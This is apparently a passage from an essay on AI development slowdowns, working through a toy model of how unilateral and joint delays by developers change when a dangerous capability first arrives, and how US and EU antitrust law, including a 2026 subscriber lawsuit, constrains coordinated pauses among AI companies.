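So the practice that spread fastest lets a company keep developing at full speed. Amodei's theory would have stronger support if a rival adopted the 14-day wait or delayed a training run because Anthropic had. Mowshowitz considers the recruiting effect real but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices mainly because they want to fit in there, which could lead the companies they turn down to overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits.

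The main objection is that a rival will use the delay to catch up. In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer "accomplishes much less" than a joint one because it mostly changes who is in front. Suppose developer A will reach a dangerous capability in week 20, B in week 24 and C in week 30, and no developer's delay affects another's progress.

| Who delays | A arrives | B arrives | C arrives | First arrival |
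|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Week 20 | Week 24 | Week 30 | Week 20 |
| A, by 6 weeks | Week 26 | Week 24 | Week 30 | Week 24 |
| A, by 12 weeks | Week 32 | Week 24 | Week 30 | Week 24 |
| A and B, by 6 weeks | Week 26 | Week 30 | Week 30 | Week 26 |
| A and B, by 12 weeks | Week 32 | Week 36 | Week 30 | Week 30 |

If A delays by six weeks, it loses the lead and the public gains four weeks. Another six-week delay by A would gain the public no more time. A developer acting alone can postpone the first arrival by at most its lead over the next developer, and a group by at most its lead over the nearest developer outside the group.

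The same limit applies to countries. Amodei says US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China neither slowed down nor lost access to chips, a slowdown by every US developer would therefore gain at most about a year, the low end of the year or two he wants. This is why he also supports controls on chip exports. The slowdown could gain more time if Chinese developers rely heavily on American discoveries, because they would then slow down too.

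Lifland's group thinks that making the risk very small will take many years and therefore require an international agreement. Anthropic's June offer leaves everyone racing until the conditions for a pause exist. The group would instead have the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. The United States would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. The United States could lose part of its lead if the negotiations dragged on.

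Anthropic would also keep some influence if it fell behind. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a developer that is not in the lead can still, to some extent, push others to improve, which weakens the case for staying ahead no matter what.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Even if every developer wanted to slow down, US law might prevent them from agreeing to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements among competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering their benefits, and judge others by their overall effect on competition. If leading developers agreed to hold back better models, customers could argue that the companies had limited output, or at least stopped competing to improve their products.

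A concern for safety may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous structures. The court held that the Sherman Act doesn't allow the defense that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would be making a similar argument if they defended an agreement to slow down by saying that competition made them careless.

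The US government may treat an agreement not to innovate as a restraint of trade, as it did in 1969 when it accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The carmakers settled without a trial. Their alleged delay harmed the public, whereas pacing AI development is supposed to protect it.

The suspicion has some basis in the case of AI. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. A joint slowdown that preserves each company's position benefits the leading companies, and it could leave customers with older models and less choice. A regulator would want to know whether the developers had agreed to a longer delay than safety required.

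Developers take less legal risk by sharing test methods or incident reports than by agreeing on a common waiting period, because courts usually weigh the benefits of industry safety standards. OpenAI's proposed limit on how intelligent models may become is probably the riskiest proposal for developers to agree on privately, because it would directly cap the quality of their products.

### Reacting to rivals without an agreement

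Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. A developer doesn't violate it by independently deciding to delay a model, even after watching its rivals delay theirs. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can't base a conspiracy case on parallel behavior alone. They must allege facts that suggest an agreement.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy should therefore be safer than a contract with OpenAI, even though parts of it depend on what competitors do. Anthropic wrote the policy for itself, published it and can change it without anyone's consent. Anthropic can also point to its own reasons for restraint, such as the risk that model weights are stolen or that models misbehave.

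But a published condition can also serve as an offer. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), several film distributors received the same letter, which named them all and asked for the same restrictions. The Supreme Court found that the distributors could form an illegal conspiracy by knowingly going along with the plan, even without a formal agreement. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a public call with analysts to offer its only major rival a truce, and Valassis settled. The commission can act against such an invitation even if the rival never accepts.

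This creates a conflict between the best design in game theory and what a company's lawyers will allow. A conditional pledge works best when rivals know exactly what they have to do and what they will get in return. "We will delay our next model by three months if Google and OpenAI do" is clear to both, but it reads like an invitation to make a deal. "We will delay our next model until independent evaluators find that we have contained the risk" is easier to defend but gives rivals no reason to join.

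A developer could reduce the conflict by making its condition depend on a public finding about safety, such as a government agency's judgment that all leading developers have adequate security. The developer would still respond to rivals' behavior but wouldn't have to negotiate with them. It should also stay away from prices, customers and release dates, and avoid private conversations about what each company will announce next.

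### The September lawsuit and proposals for relief

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The lawsuit did not name Meta.

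Public statements alone look like weak evidence of an agreement after *Twombly*. Each company can give its own reasons for worrying about safety, and OpenAI had slowed down before Amodei proposed that everyone should. The plaintiffs' case would be stronger if they could show private promises, or restraint that made sense for a company only if its rivals had agreed to it too. Altman's same-day offer to match Anthropic adds little to their case, because letting in evaluators doesn't limit what either company sells. A same-day promise to match a training delay would be legally riskier.

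Antitrust law poses a problem for the race to the top. Amodei hopes rivals will copy one another's safety measures, but a plaintiff would cite that copying as evidence against them. Even a weak case can discourage companies, as the banks' departures from the Net-Zero Banking Alliance suggest. The pressure is greater because a plaintiff who wins a private antitrust case can usually collect three times the proven loss.

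Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Each position makes sense for different measures. A company can strengthen its own security immediately, but it would take a legal risk by negotiating with competitors to limit the pace of AI development.

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to withdraw than an exemption. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement. They can also register joint research under a 1984 law that limits the damages they might owe, although that law suits shared safety research better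 than a promise to do less research.

Guidance can promise that a regulator won't sue, but it doesn't stop customers from suing, and customers brought the September lawsuit. Only a law could reliably stop them. Developers may lobby for one together under a 1961 Supreme Court ruling that allows companies to jointly seek laws that restrict competition. If Congress imposed the waiting period itself, each developer would be obeying the law and wouldn't need an agreement with its rivals.

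A US waiver also wouldn't protect developers abroad. Constantin notes that companies have nobody in Europe to ask for an equivalent. Since 2004, they have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements comply with EU competition law, although the European Commission can offer informal guidance in unusual cases. A slowdown agreed by US developers would affect their European customers too, so the companies would need to comply with the law in both places or persuade the authorities in both to require the slowdown.
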